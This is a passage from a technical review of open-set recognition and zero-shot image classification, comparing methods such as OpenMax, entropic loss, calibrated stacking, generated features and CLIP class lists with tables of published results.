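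Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early network that classifies about 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They mixed 50,000 photographs from seen classes with 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 artificial fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than a softmax threshold tuned to the same test. It is especially good at rejecting fooling images, which made up half of the inputs to be rejected, so the gain on real photographs was probably smaller.

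Bendale and Boult also prove that a threshold on the unknown class limits open space risk in logit space. The proof covers inputs far from the class means, but a new species of shark may produce nearly the same pattern of logits as a familiar one, only weaker, so they keep the ordinary probability threshold in the last step.

Later researchers mostly went back to plain thresholds. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, attribute this to the computation that extreme-value fits require.

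### Training with stand-in unknowns

All of the methods so far use the network's existing features. If zebras and wildebeest overlap in those features, no score computed from them can separate the two. Retraining might, if it includes examples from outside the known classes. These examples are the labelled negatives described in the first section, and they stand in for the unknown classes that nobody can collect.

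An old approach gives the network one more output, a "garbage" class, and trains it to put all the stand-ins there. Dhamija and colleagues proposed the entropic open-set loss instead, which adds no output. With N seen classes, the loss for one training image is:

- seen image of class c: −log p_c
- stand-in image: −(1/N) × (log p_1 + … + log p_N)

The upper line is the usual training loss. The lower one is smallest when all N probabilities equal 1/N, so the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it meets a stand-in. An ordinary threshold then catches the input. Their Objectosphere loss adds a term for the length of the feature vector, ‖F‖:

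- seen image: λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- stand-in image: λ × ‖F‖²

The Objectosphere loss penalises images from seen classes whose feature vectors are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and stand-ins for unknown classes whose feature vectors have nonzero length. Short feature vectors produce logits that are close together, so the class probabilities are nearly even. The length of the vector also helps to separate seen classes from unknown ones.

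Retraining alters the features, so it can change the label predicted for any input. Bisgin and colleagues measured this for the entropic loss in three experiments on ImageNet classes. Accuracy with no rejection rose from 67.8% to 68.4% in one experiment, and fell from 68.3% to 66.4% and from 77.7% to 76.3% in the other two. Accuracy fell where the stand-ins closely resembled the seen classes, and the researchers suspect they gave the stand-ins too much weight in training. Differences this small might change with another training run.

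A more serious problem is that training on stand-ins mostly helps the network reject those same classes. In the last experiment, the unknown classes resembled the seen ones about as much as the stand-ins did. Bisgin and colleagues set the threshold to accept 10% of the inputs that the network should reject. When those inputs were new photographs of the stand-in classes, the entropic loss raised the share of seen inputs that the network accepted and named correctly from 43% to 66%. When they came from classes absent from training, the share rose only from 54% to 57%. An ecologist who knows that the cameras will mostly catch cows and empty grassland should train on both, but this will help much less with an antelope that nobody expected.

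Some methods create artificial examples of unknown classes. PROSER, for example, blends the intermediate features of two images from different seen classes and trains the network to treat the blend as unknown. In the same experiment, it did slightly worse than a plain softmax threshold (52% against 54%).

### Better classifiers reject better

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that were more accurate on their known classes were also better at rejecting unknown ones, though one might expect a close fit to the known classes to have the opposite effect. They trained a small network on some of the classes in standard collections of handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs of objects, and held back the rest as unknowns. They used a plain softmax threshold and two versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns a point in feature space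 for what each class is *not*. Across methods and collections, AUROC rose almost linearly with closed-set accuracy, with a correlation of 0.95.

That figure calls for caution because it pools easy collections with hard ones. Digits are easier than photographs both to classify and to tell apart from other things, which would produce a correlation even if better training did not improve rejection. Vaze and colleagues' larger experiment mostly avoids this problem by always using the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as the seen classes and varying only the network. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to the seen ones and 0.63 when they were distant. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, though these come from only a few networks.

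They then applied the correlation by training the baseline properly. Longer training, stronger image distortions and label smoothing (which softens the training targets a little) raised its average AUROC over six benchmarks from 79.0% to 92.8%. Scoring inputs by the largest logit instead of the largest probability raised it to 94.6%. The stronger version of ARPL reached 94.5% with the same improved training. Almost nine-tenths of the baseline's gain therefore came from ordinary good practice in classification, and earlier papers had been outperforming a badly trained baseline. A few specialised methods still had an advantage. OpenHybrid, which adds a model of how likely each feature vector is, scored 95.0% on one photograph collection, against 93.6% for the improved baseline.

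Improvements that raise AUROC for detecting unseen classes also raise accuracy on seen classes, so up to a point a classifier can get better at both. But this correlation comes from comparing different networks. Making the rejection threshold stricter on a given network still rejects some inputs the network would have classified correctly.

Vaze and colleagues' explanation is only partly convincing. A well-trained network tends to be well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. If unknown inputs receive low probabilities, a better calibrated network should detect them better. But calibration describes how a network behaves on inputs like its training data, and it does not guarantee anything about inputs from unknown classes.

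The Semantic Shift Benchmark was proposed to address weaknesses in earlier benchmarks. In one of these, a network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks had to reject bees and babies, which it might do from the background alone. The new benchmark uses ImageNet along with collections of bird species, car models and aircraft types, and grades the unknown classes by how much they resemble the seen ones. On birds, the logit baseline had an AUROC of 88.3% for the easy unknown classes and 79.3% for the hard ones. On ImageNet, increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while switching from the easy set to the hard one lowered it by five or six.

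### When the unknown classes resemble the seen ones

Bisgin and colleagues' comparison complicates the case for the logit baseline. They tested every combination of three training methods and five scoring methods on the same type of network. The easiest of their three tests was the earlier one, with dog breeds as the seen classes and objects and food as the unknowns. The middle test also used dogs as the seen classes, but its unknowns were other four-legged animals. In the hardest test, seen and unknown classes came from the same broad groups.

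The table gives the drop in accuracy on seen classes, in percentage points, when the threshold accepts 10% of unknown inputs. Each drop is relative to the ordinary network with no rejection, so it includes any accuracy lost through retraining.

| | Distant unknowns | Intermediate | Similar unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before rejection | 67.8% | 68.3% | 77.7% |
| Softmax threshold | 12.9 | 24.3 | 23.7 |
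| Logit threshold | 2.2 | 18.1 | 25.8 |
| OpenMax | 6.2 | 26.7 | 23.1 |
| Entropic loss, softmax threshold | 1.2 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| Entropic loss, OpenMax | 0.7 | 18.1 | 20.3 |

With the right method, rejecting inputs from distant unknown classes barely reduces accuracy. A dog classifier, for example, can reject nine out of ten cars and pizzas and lose about two points of accuracy, without retraining. When the unknown classes are similar to the known ones, every method loses at least 20 points, and the difference between the best and worst methods is much smaller than that loss. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that nothing they tried gave a reasonable improvement over a softmax threshold for similar classes.

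Of the methods that need no retraining, the logit threshold is the best in the left column and the worst in the right. But its AUROC in the hardest test was higher than the softmax threshold's, 0.836 against 0.801, so ranking the two by AUROC, Vaze and colleagues' measure, would reverse their order in the right column. This is probably because, as explained earlier, a softmax threshold tends to refuse inputs from seen classes that the classifier was about to misclassify. Those refusals lose no correct answers, but they lower AUROC.

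### Detecting what is missing

In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why logit scores work. According to this hypothesis, methods that use these scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than novelty itself.

A network trained to distinguish wildebeest from hyenas learns features that help with that task, such as horns or a sloping back. Training doesn't reward it for detecting stripes. When it is shown a zebra, the horn features activate weakly and the wildebeest logit is low, so a threshold rejects the image. The network may reject the zebra without using the stripes that a person would notice.

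The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake. If a zebra, an unseen class, stands next to a wildebeest, the wildebeest's horns keep the score high and the zebra goes unnoticed. Dietterich and Guyer give this kind of scene, a novel object beside a familiar one, as a case where familiarity scores fail. Conversely, a wildebeest half hidden by a bush lacks some of its usual features and may be rejected as new. Bendale and Boult found a related case with a photograph of a lizard and a jeep, both seen classes. OpenMax rejected the full photograph but accepted each object when the photograph was cropped to show it alone.

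The hypothesis also fits the larger results. A more accurate network has learned more features that distinguish its classes, so an unknown animal will lack more of them, and AUROC rises with accuracy. Unknown classes that resemble the seen ones share their features, which explains the poor results in the right-hand column of the table. The hypothesis can also account for the exception that Vaze and colleagues report. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, did not follow the trend, but they had been trained on the supposedly unknown categories before the experiment began, so they had a reason to learn features such as stripes.

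The evidence on feature strength is more mixed. Vaze and colleagues cite earlier findings that unknown inputs produce shorter feature vectors, as expected if fewer features respond. But in large networks, unknown inputs tend to produce longer vectors, so a 2024 method called PostMax divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. A weak overall response is therefore an unreliable sign of novelty. This does not refute the hypothesis, since a long vector can still lack the features that a particular class needs.

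### Results from 2026

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) works on the features directly. It builds on training methods that pack each class into a tight cluster and keep the clusters apart, which leaves more room for unknown inputs and so lowers open space risk. Those methods use label smoothing. If the smoothing is 20%, the training target for a wildebeest photograph is 80% wildebeest, and the other 20% is spread evenly over all the classes. *SmoothOperator* varies this amount for each photograph. A photograph that is already well separated from competing classes gets more smoothing, and one that the network could easily confuse gets less, which pulls it harder towards its own cluster.

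On the birds, cars and aircraft of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the change mostly helped a little. The advertised gain of up to 4.7% is a relative increase in OSCR area, from 64.5% to 67.5%, on the hard aircraft classes with one of the four training methods and one of the four scores. With the strongest training method, most gains were under one point. Closed-set accuracy rose in eleven of twelve comparisons and fell by half a point in the other. The method alters the features and can change labels, but in these tests it slightly improved accuracy on the seen classes overall.

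However, even with the best training method and the new smoothing, a softmax threshold reached an AUROC of only about 73% on hard bird species, which shows that similar species remain difficult. Vaze and colleagues had reported 79% five years earlier, but the two teams pretrained their networks differently before training them on birds, so the lower figure does not show that methods have become worse.

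Bahavan and colleagues' results are also relevant to the two older disputes. Their four basic training methods rank the same by accuracy and by AUROC on birds, and only the bottom two switch places on cars and aircraft, much as Vaze and colleagues would predict. The choice between softmax and logits again depends on how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Across the twelve combinations of basic training method and dataset, the logit threshold had the larger OSCR area in ten of the easy tests, and the softmax threshold did in ten of the hard ones. The gaps were always under two points and often no larger than the variation between training runs, but the pattern matches Bisgin and colleagues' table.

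*Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the objects are nearly identical. Kargın collected 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarfs around the Polish city of Wrocław, many made in series that share one style. The system is not trained on these photographs. It uses DINOv3, an image encoder trained on unlabeled images, and names the statue whose reference photograph has the most similar features. It identified 94.4% of the photographs correctly. To simulate unknown statues, Kargın removed every reference photograph of the pictured statue and ran the system again.

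When the similarity threshold was set to accept 90% of the known statues, the system also accepted 21.6% of the unknown ones. Kargın then tried the margin, the difference in similarity between the best match and the second-best statue. At the same 90%, the share of unknown statues accepted fell to 7.7%. With the older encoder DINOv2, it fell from 38.3% to 19.6%. The margin works here for much the same reason that softmax does better on hard classes, which is that both depend on how far ahead the best match is. An unknown dwarf from a familiar series may look very like several known ones, so its best similarity is high but its margin is small.

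The 90% includes known statues that the system accepted but misnamed. Without a threshold, the system names 94.4% correctly, so the share it both accepts and names correctly must be between 84.4% and 90%, which is 4.4 to 10 points lower. Real use would probably be harder. Two photographers took about two-thirds of the pictures, and when Kargın withheld all reference photographs by the person who took the query, the encoder's accuracy was 85.2% on the statues that could still be tested. The rejection figures were measured without withholding those photographs.

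The same trade-off appears outside image classification. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) use a software agent's answers to multiple-choice questions to identify which language model runs it. In one experiment, the system had profiles of 20 models and was also tested on five models without profiles. They set the threshold by a target false-rejection rate, the share of answers from known models that they were willing to reject.

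| Target false-rejection rate | Unknown models rejected | Known models correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

Accuracy on the known models falls by almost exactly as much as the target allows. Without rejection, the system identifies these models correctly more than 99% of the time, so nearly all the known inputs it rejects would have been identified correctly. With a less accurate classifier, more of the rejections would prevent errors.

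The trade-off also worsens with each step. Going from 1% to 5% gains 10.2 points on unknown models and loses 3.9 on known ones, while going from 5% to 10% gains 4.6 and loses 4.9. If all mistakes matter equally, the first step is worthwhile only when more than about 28% of the agents run unknown models, and the second only when more than half do.

The system also rejected fewer unknown models when it knew more classes. At the 1% target, it rejected 95.5% of them when it had profiles of five models and 79.7% when it had profiles of 20. With more profiles, an unknown model is more likely to resemble one closely enough to be accepted.

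## Naming unseen classes from descriptions

A good rejection threshold can stop a classifier from labeling a zebra as a wildebeest, but to name the zebra, the classifier needs a link between the name and the animal's appearance. Early zero-shot methods took this link from a table of attributes. Animals with Attributes, a standard test collection, gives values for 85 attributes, such as stripes and hooves, for each of 50 kinds of animal. A method trains on photographs of 40 of the animals, then uses the table to identify photographs of the other ten.

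### Matching a picture to a description

Direct Attribute Prediction, one of the oldest methods, trains a yes-or-no classifier for each attribute on the seen animals. For a new picture x, it picks the class with the largest product:

p(a_1|x)/p(a_1) × p(a_2|x)/p(a_2) × … × p(a_M|x)/p(a_M)

Here a_m is the table's value for attribute m of that class, and p(a_m) is how common the value is among the training classes. Suppose the attribute classifiers give a picture a probability of 0.9 for stripes and 0.8 for hooves. Without the denominators, zebra scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while giraffe, which has hooves but no stripes, scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The product treats attributes as independent, but hooves and grazing usually occur together, so the method counts much the same evidence twice and its probabilities are too extreme.

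Later methods learn a single score for how well a picture fits a description. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, give the form that several of them share:

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

θ(x) is the picture's list of features, φ(y) is the description of class y as a list of numbers, and W is a grid of weights, one for each pairing of a feature with an attribute. Training adjusts W until each picture scores higher with its own class's description than with any other seen class's, by a set margin. The weights do not belong to any particular class, so they also produce a score for zebra as soon as someone supplies its description. In effect, W carries the picture into the space of descriptions, and the classifier picks the class that fits best there.

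Filling in a table of attributes takes expert work, so other methods use word vectors. A word vector is a list of several hundred numbers that a program learns from text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. ConSE combines word vectors with an ordinary classifier. If the classifier gives a picture 60% for horse and 40% for tiger, ConSE averages the two word vectors in those proportions and picks the name with the nearest vector, ideally "zebra". A weakness of this approach is that animals that look nothing alike, such as lions and zebras, can have similar vectors because people write about them in the same sentences.

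Chao and colleagues measured how much information a class's name leaves out. Using 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen classes from ImageNet, they compared word vectors for the class names with the averaged features of real photographs. The area under the seen-unseen accuracy curve was 0.04 with word vectors, 0.08 with the features of one photograph per class, 0.20 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled photographs of all 2,000 classes scored 0.35. Ten photographs of a new class are therefore worth using if they can be found, although the class then no longer counts as unseen.

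### Why tests on unseen classes alone flatter the method

The original zero-shot test uses only pictures from unseen classes, and the classifier chooses only among the names of those classes. On Animals with Attributes, this means a choice among ten animals, excluding seen ones such as horse and tiger. Chao and colleagues held out 20% of the photographs of seen animals, mixed them with the photographs of unseen ones, and had the classifier choose among all 50 names. They did the same with a collection of 200 bird species, 50 of them unseen.

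| Method and collection | Unseen, unseen names only | Unseen, all names | Seen, seen names only | Seen, all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynC, animals | 73.4% | 0.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| ConSE, animals | 63.7% | 9.5% | 76.9% | 75.9% |
| SynC, birds | 54.4% | 13.2% | 73.0% | 72.0% |

SynC, the best method on the original test, builds the classifier for each class by blending shared base classifiers according to the class's description. Its 0.4% accuracy is worse than the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 names. For every method tested, adding the descriptions lowered accuracy on the seen classes by at most one percentage point, but only because the classifier almost never used the new names.

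Chao and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. Training raises the horse score on pictures of horses and lowers it on pictures of the other seen animals. The training pictures include no zebras, so nothing lowers the horse score on zebras. Their ImageNet experiment supports this explanation. When they trained the classifier on labelled photographs of all 2,000 classes, the bias disappeared and choosing the class with the highest unadjusted score worked well, so the length of the list was not the cause.

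The old tests also included supposedly unseen classes that image networks had already been trained on with labelled pictures. Nearly all methods take their image features from a network pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and Xian and colleagues pointed out that some of the test classes were among those 1,000. They made new splits that avoid this overlap. They also released Animals with Attributes 2, which has the same 50 classes as the original dataset and 37,322 freely licensed photographs, because copyright had prevented the original images from being shared.

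Changpinyo and colleagues collected results on both kinds of split with the same image features. On the original animals, accuracy among unseen names fell from 78.4% to 60.4% for SynC and from 80.6% to 53.0% for SAE. On birds, SynC's accuracy barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.4%. Some of the drop on animals may come from a harder set of ten test animals rather than from the leak. The 73.4% in the table above comes from an old split, so it was probably too high even as a measure of accuracy among unseen names.

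### Calibrated stacking

Chao and colleagues' remedy for the bias is to subtract a constant γ from the score of every seen class before picking the highest:

predicted class = the class c with the largest f_c(x) − γ × [1 if c is seen, 0 if not]

Suppose a photograph of a zebra scores 0.62 for horse, a seen class, and 0.55 for zebra. Subtracting γ = 0.1 from the horse score lowers it to 0.52, so the classifier correctly chooses zebra. But if a photograph of a horse scores 0.60 for horse and 0.53 for zebra, the same subtraction lowers the horse score to 0.50, and the classifier wrongly chooses zebra. Horse leads by 0.07 in both photographs, so any constant large enough to correct the first classification also makes the second wrong.

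The rule never changes how the seen classes rank against each other. A correctly classified picture of a horse stays correct as long as the horse score exceeds the highest unseen-class score by more than γ. As γ grows, accuracy on seen classes can therefore only fall or stay level, and accuracy on unseen classes can only rise or stay level. Chao and colleagues suggest interpreting γ as a prior belief about how likely a picture is to show an unseen class.

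A separate novelty detector can instead be placed before the classifier. If the detector flags a picture as unusual, the classifier chooses among the unseen names, and otherwise among the seen ones. Chao and colleagues tried two detectors from earlier work. One fits a mixture of bell curves to the features of the seen classes, and the other, LoOP, converts the distance from the nearest seen classes into an outlier probability. With SynC on animals, calibrated stacking had an area of 0.583 under the seen-unseen accuracy curve, against 0.424 and 0.373 for the two detectors. On birds, the figures were 0.356, 0.199 and 0.224, in the same order.

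Calibrated stacking is a kind of novelty detector whose novelty score is the best unseen-class score minus the best seen-class score. It has the clear advantage of using the description of the zebra. The separate detectors measure only how unusual the picture is compared with the seen animals, so an odd photograph of a horse can get a higher novelty score than a clear one of a zebra.

The accuracy that the rule loses on seen classes varies widely between collections. The table uses Changpinyo and colleagues' results for SynC on the corrected splits, with all seen and unseen class names as candidates and γ chosen by cross-validation to give a high harmonic mean. The last column gives the share of pictures that must come from unseen classes before the rule reduces the total number of errors, counting all errors equally.

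| | Unseen accuracy | Seen accuracy | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (second version) | 4.5% → 50.1% | 90.8% → 81.8% | 16% |
| Birds | 15.4% → 50.1% | 69.0% → 45.4% | 40% |
| Scenes | 7.8% → 41.0% | 45.7% → 41.4% | 11% |

Accuracy falls most on seen birds, probably because the unseen species look so similar that seen species rarely outscore them by much. At a site where 5% of photographs show unseen species, the losses would outweigh the gains in all three settings. A smaller constant would reduce both the losses on seen classes and the gains on unseen ones.

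### Making up features for unseen classes

If the bias arises because no zebra appears in training, one remedy is to generate artificial examples. Xian, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning*, used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The first, the generator, takes a class description and random noise and produces a list of 2,048 image features. The second learns to distinguish these from the features of real photographs, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The generator also incurs a penalty when a classifier trained on real features cannot recognise the class of the generated ones.

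The generator trains on seen classes only. It can then turn the zebra's description into any number of sets of zebra features, each with different noise. An ordinary softmax classifier trains on real features for the seen classes and generated ones for the unseen classes. Because the classifier now trains on both horse and zebra features, it learns to give zebra-like features a lower horse score. The method generates features rather than whole pictures because synthetic pictures of the time were too poor to train a classifier.

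The invented features can also be used to retrain older methods. Xian and colleagues did this with ALE, which uses the shared score F above. On animals, its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 47.6% for unseen classes and fell from 76.1% to 57.2% for seen classes. Changpinyo and colleagues later applied calibrated stacking to ALE on the same splits, so the two approaches can be compared.

| ALE (unseen / seen accuracy) | Unchanged | With invented features | With a constant subtracted |
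|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 16.8% / 76.1% | 47.6% / 57.2% | 48.6% / 76.6% |
| Birds | 23.7% / 62.8% | 40.2% / 59.3% | 50.7% / 45.7% |
| Scenes | 21.8% / 33.1% | 41.3% / 31.1% | 40.6% / 31.9% |

On animals, subtracting a constant matched the unseen accuracy of invented features without the loss of 19 points on seen classes. Seen accuracy rose by half a point, which the subtraction alone cannot cause, so the two teams' versions of ALE must differ slightly. On scenes, the two remedies performed equally well, and on birds they made different trade-offs between seen and unseen accuracy. Subtracting a constant could therefore have achieved much of the early gain from invented features.

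When only unseen names were available, invented features raised ALE's accuracy from 59.9% to 68.2% on animals and from 54.9% to 61.5% on birds. Calibrated stacking cannot change those figures because its constant leaves the order of the unseen classes as it was. The loss on seen classes varies with the classifier. For a method called ESZSL, invented features raised unseen accuracy on animals from 6.6% to 31.1% and lowered seen accuracy by only 2.8 points.

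### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores have improved since then, especially on birds. *Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a harmonic mean of 75.9% on birds and 73.3% on the second version of the animals dataset, compared with 54.2% and 65.9% for the best calibrated methods in Changpinyo and colleagues' comparison. Better image networks may account for part of the gain. The new method's unseen accuracy on animals is 64.6%, which implies a seen accuracy of about 85%, still about 20 points higher. *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) likewise notes that many existing methods still do far better on seen classes than on unseen classes.

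Both old remedies are still in use. *Mutually Causal Semantic Distillation Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) adds 1 to the score of every unseen class, which has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the score of every seen class. *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) generates 1,800 synthetic sets of features for each class in the animal collection and 500 for each class in the bird collection.

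*CAST* (2026) adds unseen classes to a finished classifier, which is close to what an ecologist with a working system would want. It takes the class descriptions from the text half of CLIP, a vision-language model. In the easier test, where the only names to choose from were those of unseen classes, accuracy across 11 classifiers and four versions of CLIP was mostly between 60% and 80% on unseen animals but only 22% to 36% on unseen birds. *CAST* attributes the difference to the descriptions, because the unseen animals share broad attributes with the seen ones, whereas the fine distinctions between bird species mostly have no counterpart among the seen classes.

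Video shows a similar imbalance. *On Aligning Hierarchical Standardized Embedding for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2026) reports a harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy of 67.3% on one collection of human actions. When the method chooses only among unseen names, its accuracy there is 56.0%. Adding seen names to the choices should not raise that figure, so seen accuracy must be at least 84%. On a more varied collection of sounds and scenes, the harmonic mean was only 18.6%.

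### When some classes have no description

All of these tests assume that someone has described every class the classifier will meet. Suppose the camera photographs a zebra, which has a description, and an aardvark, which does not. The classifier should name the zebra and reject the aardvark, while still correctly labelling the wildebeest it was trained on. Marmoreo, Davila Carrazco and colleagues (2021), in *Learning without Seeing nor Knowing*, called this problem open zero-shot learning. To test it, they deleted the descriptions of half the unseen classes in the corrected splits, which left 40 seen, five unseen and five unknown animals.

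They first trained a classifier on real features for seen classes and synthetic ones for unseen classes, with OpenMax in place of softmax. It rejected few unknowns. Their results table for birds lists a precision of 3.35% and a recall of 70.16% for rejections, but these figures cannot be right. Rejecting 70% of the roughly 1,500 unknown birds would mean about 1,000 correct rejections. At a precision of 3.35%, that would require rejecting about 31,000 photographs, and the whole collection has 11,788. The table probably swaps the precision and recall columns, since the text gives the recall on animals as 22%, close to the figure the table lists as precision. If so, OpenMax caught 22% of the unknown animals and 3% of the unknown birds.

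Marmoreo and colleagues then made stand-ins for the unknown classes by blending the features of two classes, and trained the classifier to reject the blends. With their strongest feature generator, the average F-score on unseen animals rose from 55.5% to 60.6%, and on seen animals it stayed near 71.5%. On birds, the unseen score fell by 0.6 points and the seen score rose by 1.3. The blends therefore did little harm to seen classes, although an F-score combines wrong names with missed ones, so it does not separately measure how many correct answers were lost.

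In *Learning Adversarial Semantic Embeddings for Zero-Shot Recognition in Open Worlds*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) focused on the hardest part, telling described classes from undescribed ones when the classifier has real pictures of neither. They left seen classes out of the main test. They generated features for five unseen animal classes, trained a classifier on them, and applied the usual rejection scores. The largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 47.5%, the largest logit 46.7% and OpenMax 49.9%, all slightly worse than chance. The best existing rejection score reached 67.9%.

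Their own method, ASE, makes up 50 descriptions around each unseen class. These are close to the real description but produce features that the existing classifier scores low. For the zebra, they might describe animals that are almost zebras. ASE then turns the made-up descriptions into features and trains a new classifier with an extra "unknown" output. AUROC on animals rose to 82.0%, and accuracy on unseen animals before any rejection was 72.3%, about the same as for the other methods. Blended features, which had helped Marmoreo and colleagues, produced an AUROC of only 25.3% in this test. When Li and colleagues added the seen classes, ASE's AUROC was 78.7% on animals and 61.8% on scenes, but those results measure only detection, not how many seen pictures still got the right name.

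In *Learning to Identify Seen, Unseen and Unknown in the Open World* (2025), Parameswaran, Fang and colleagues did measure accuracy on all three groups. Their system sorts pictures in two stages. The first compares each picture with the descriptions of the seen classes and assigns the best-matching class if the match passes a threshold. The remaining pictures go to a second stage, trained on generated features, which either assigns each one to an unseen class or rejects it. The table compares this system with GSMFlow, which also generates features but never rejects a picture. The two-stage system uses GSMFlow's generated features with a different classifier, so the accuracy losses include the effect of changing the classifier.

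| | Seen, no rejection → two-stage | Unseen, no rejection → two-stage | Unknown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.9% → 69.5% | 82.3% → 47.9% | 51.6% |
| Birds | 63.7% → 46.1% | 71.4% → 41.9% | 53.8% |
| Flowers | 88.7% → 80.1% | 88.2% → 51.1% | 61.1% |
| Scenes | 31.5% → 29.3% | 37.7% → 31.7% | 40.8% |

Accuracy falls most on unseen classes, by 29 points or more in three of the four collections. One would expect this if pictures of unseen classes fit their descriptions only loosely, since a threshold strict enough to exclude the aardvark would then exclude many zebras too. For example, if 90 of 100 animal photographs show seen classes, five show unseen classes and five show unknown ones, the classifier handles about 76 correctly without rejection and about 68 with the two-stage system.

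On the animals, a plain softmax threshold on GSMFlow's features rejected 83.3% of the unknown ones but correctly named only 60.4% of the seen and 43.1% of the unseen ones. Parameswaran and colleagues' overall score, a harmonic mean that gives seen classes half the weight, was 57.8% for the threshold and 57.9% for the two-stage system. On flowers, the two-stage system scored 65.5% and the threshold 36.8%.

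### Anticipated classes and reliable confidence

Dymond's objection that zero-shot classification works only on anticipated classes holds for naming, but anticipating a class can take very little effort. Changpinyo and colleagues gave their classifiers word vectors for 20,345 unseen ImageNet classes, far more than anyone would describe by hand. The best combination of word vectors and a hierarchy of word meanings was 2.18% accurate, which is more than 400 times better than chance but still useless for sorting photographs. With a list that long, poor descriptions limit the classifier more than failing to anticipate classes does.

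Descriptions can also help a classifier reject classes that nobody anticipated, but not name them. ASE builds its stand-ins from the descriptions of unseen classes, and these stand-ins improved the detection of animals that had no description.

Dymond also criticizes zero-shot methods for often lacking reliable confidence estimates, which rules them out for fully autonomous systems that cannot tolerate many errors. Later evidence mostly supports him. In Li and colleagues' test, an undescribed animal received a higher top probability than a described one slightly more than half the time. Despite its name, calibrated stacking does not solve this, because shifting the scores of all seen classes by the same amount does not make the probabilities match how often the classifier is right.

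The reliability of the confidence scores depends on what the unknown class looks like. Li and colleagues also tested ASE on different kinds of unknowns, using unseen birds as the described classes and setting the threshold to accept 95% of the described birds. At that threshold, ASE accepted only 5% of flower photographs but 69% of photographs of undescribed birds.

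## What a longer class list does to a vision-language model

The zero-shot methods described so far need an expert's table or a word vector for every class. A vision-language model instead learns from pictures with ordinary captions, so a user can add zebras to its class list by typing "zebra".

### How CLIP classifies a picture

OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how the model learned from 400 million pictures paired with captions.

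1. **Encoding.** An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. CLIP scales both lists to length one and multiplies them together, which gives their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.
2. **Training on pairs.** Training takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and computes all N × N similarities. It raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers the others. For picture i, the loss is

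   −log { exp(s_ii/τ) / [exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_iN/τ)] }

   where s_ij is the similarity of picture i to caption j. The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. A matching loss compares each caption with all the pictures.
3. **Classification.** CLIP places each class name in a template and encodes the result. To tell dogs from cats, as OpenAI's *CLIP* explains, it checks whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" is the likelier partner for the picture.

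The last step is the same softmax, with encoded class names in place of learned class weights. In the released models τ is about 0.01, so a difference of 0.01 in similarity becomes a difference of about 1 in the logits. Suppose a zebra photograph has similarities of 0.27 to wildebeest, 0.25 to buffalo and 0.24 to hyena. Softmax gives 84%, 11% and 4%, as it did for the ordinary classifier at the start. If the user adds "zebra" and its similarity is 0.28, zebra gets 70% and wildebeest drops to 26%.

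CLIP encodes each class name separately, so adding a name doesn't change an image's similarity to the existing names. The image either keeps its old label or takes the new one. Adding "zebra" can therefore make a correct label for a wildebeest photograph wrong, but it can't make a wrong label correct, so accuracy on the old classes can only fall or stay level as the list grows. CLIP also has no set of labelled classes to be biased towards. That bias kept earlier methods from ever predicting "zebra", which also prevented them from mislabelling a wildebeest as one.

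Class names need careful wording. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that "maillot" appears in two ImageNet classes, one defined as tights for dancers and the other as a swimsuit. OpenAI wrote its own list of ImageNet names for CLIP. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that wording still matters for newer models, including Google's SigLIP 2. In *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments* (2026), Knoop, Samuelson and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 photographs from the coast of Oahu and found that changing the wording substantially improved recognition of several coastal classes. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that even changing capitalisation or punctuation can reorder CLIP's search results.

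### Extensibility and stability

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured what happens as a class list grows. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, such as insects, flowers and trees. Their starting point is the average accuracy when the model chooses only among the five names in the picture's own group. They then define two measures:

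extensibility = average of Acc(pictures from groups 1 to i, names from groups 1 to i), for i = 1 to 20

stability = average of Acc(pictures from one group, names from that group and i others), for i = 1 to 19

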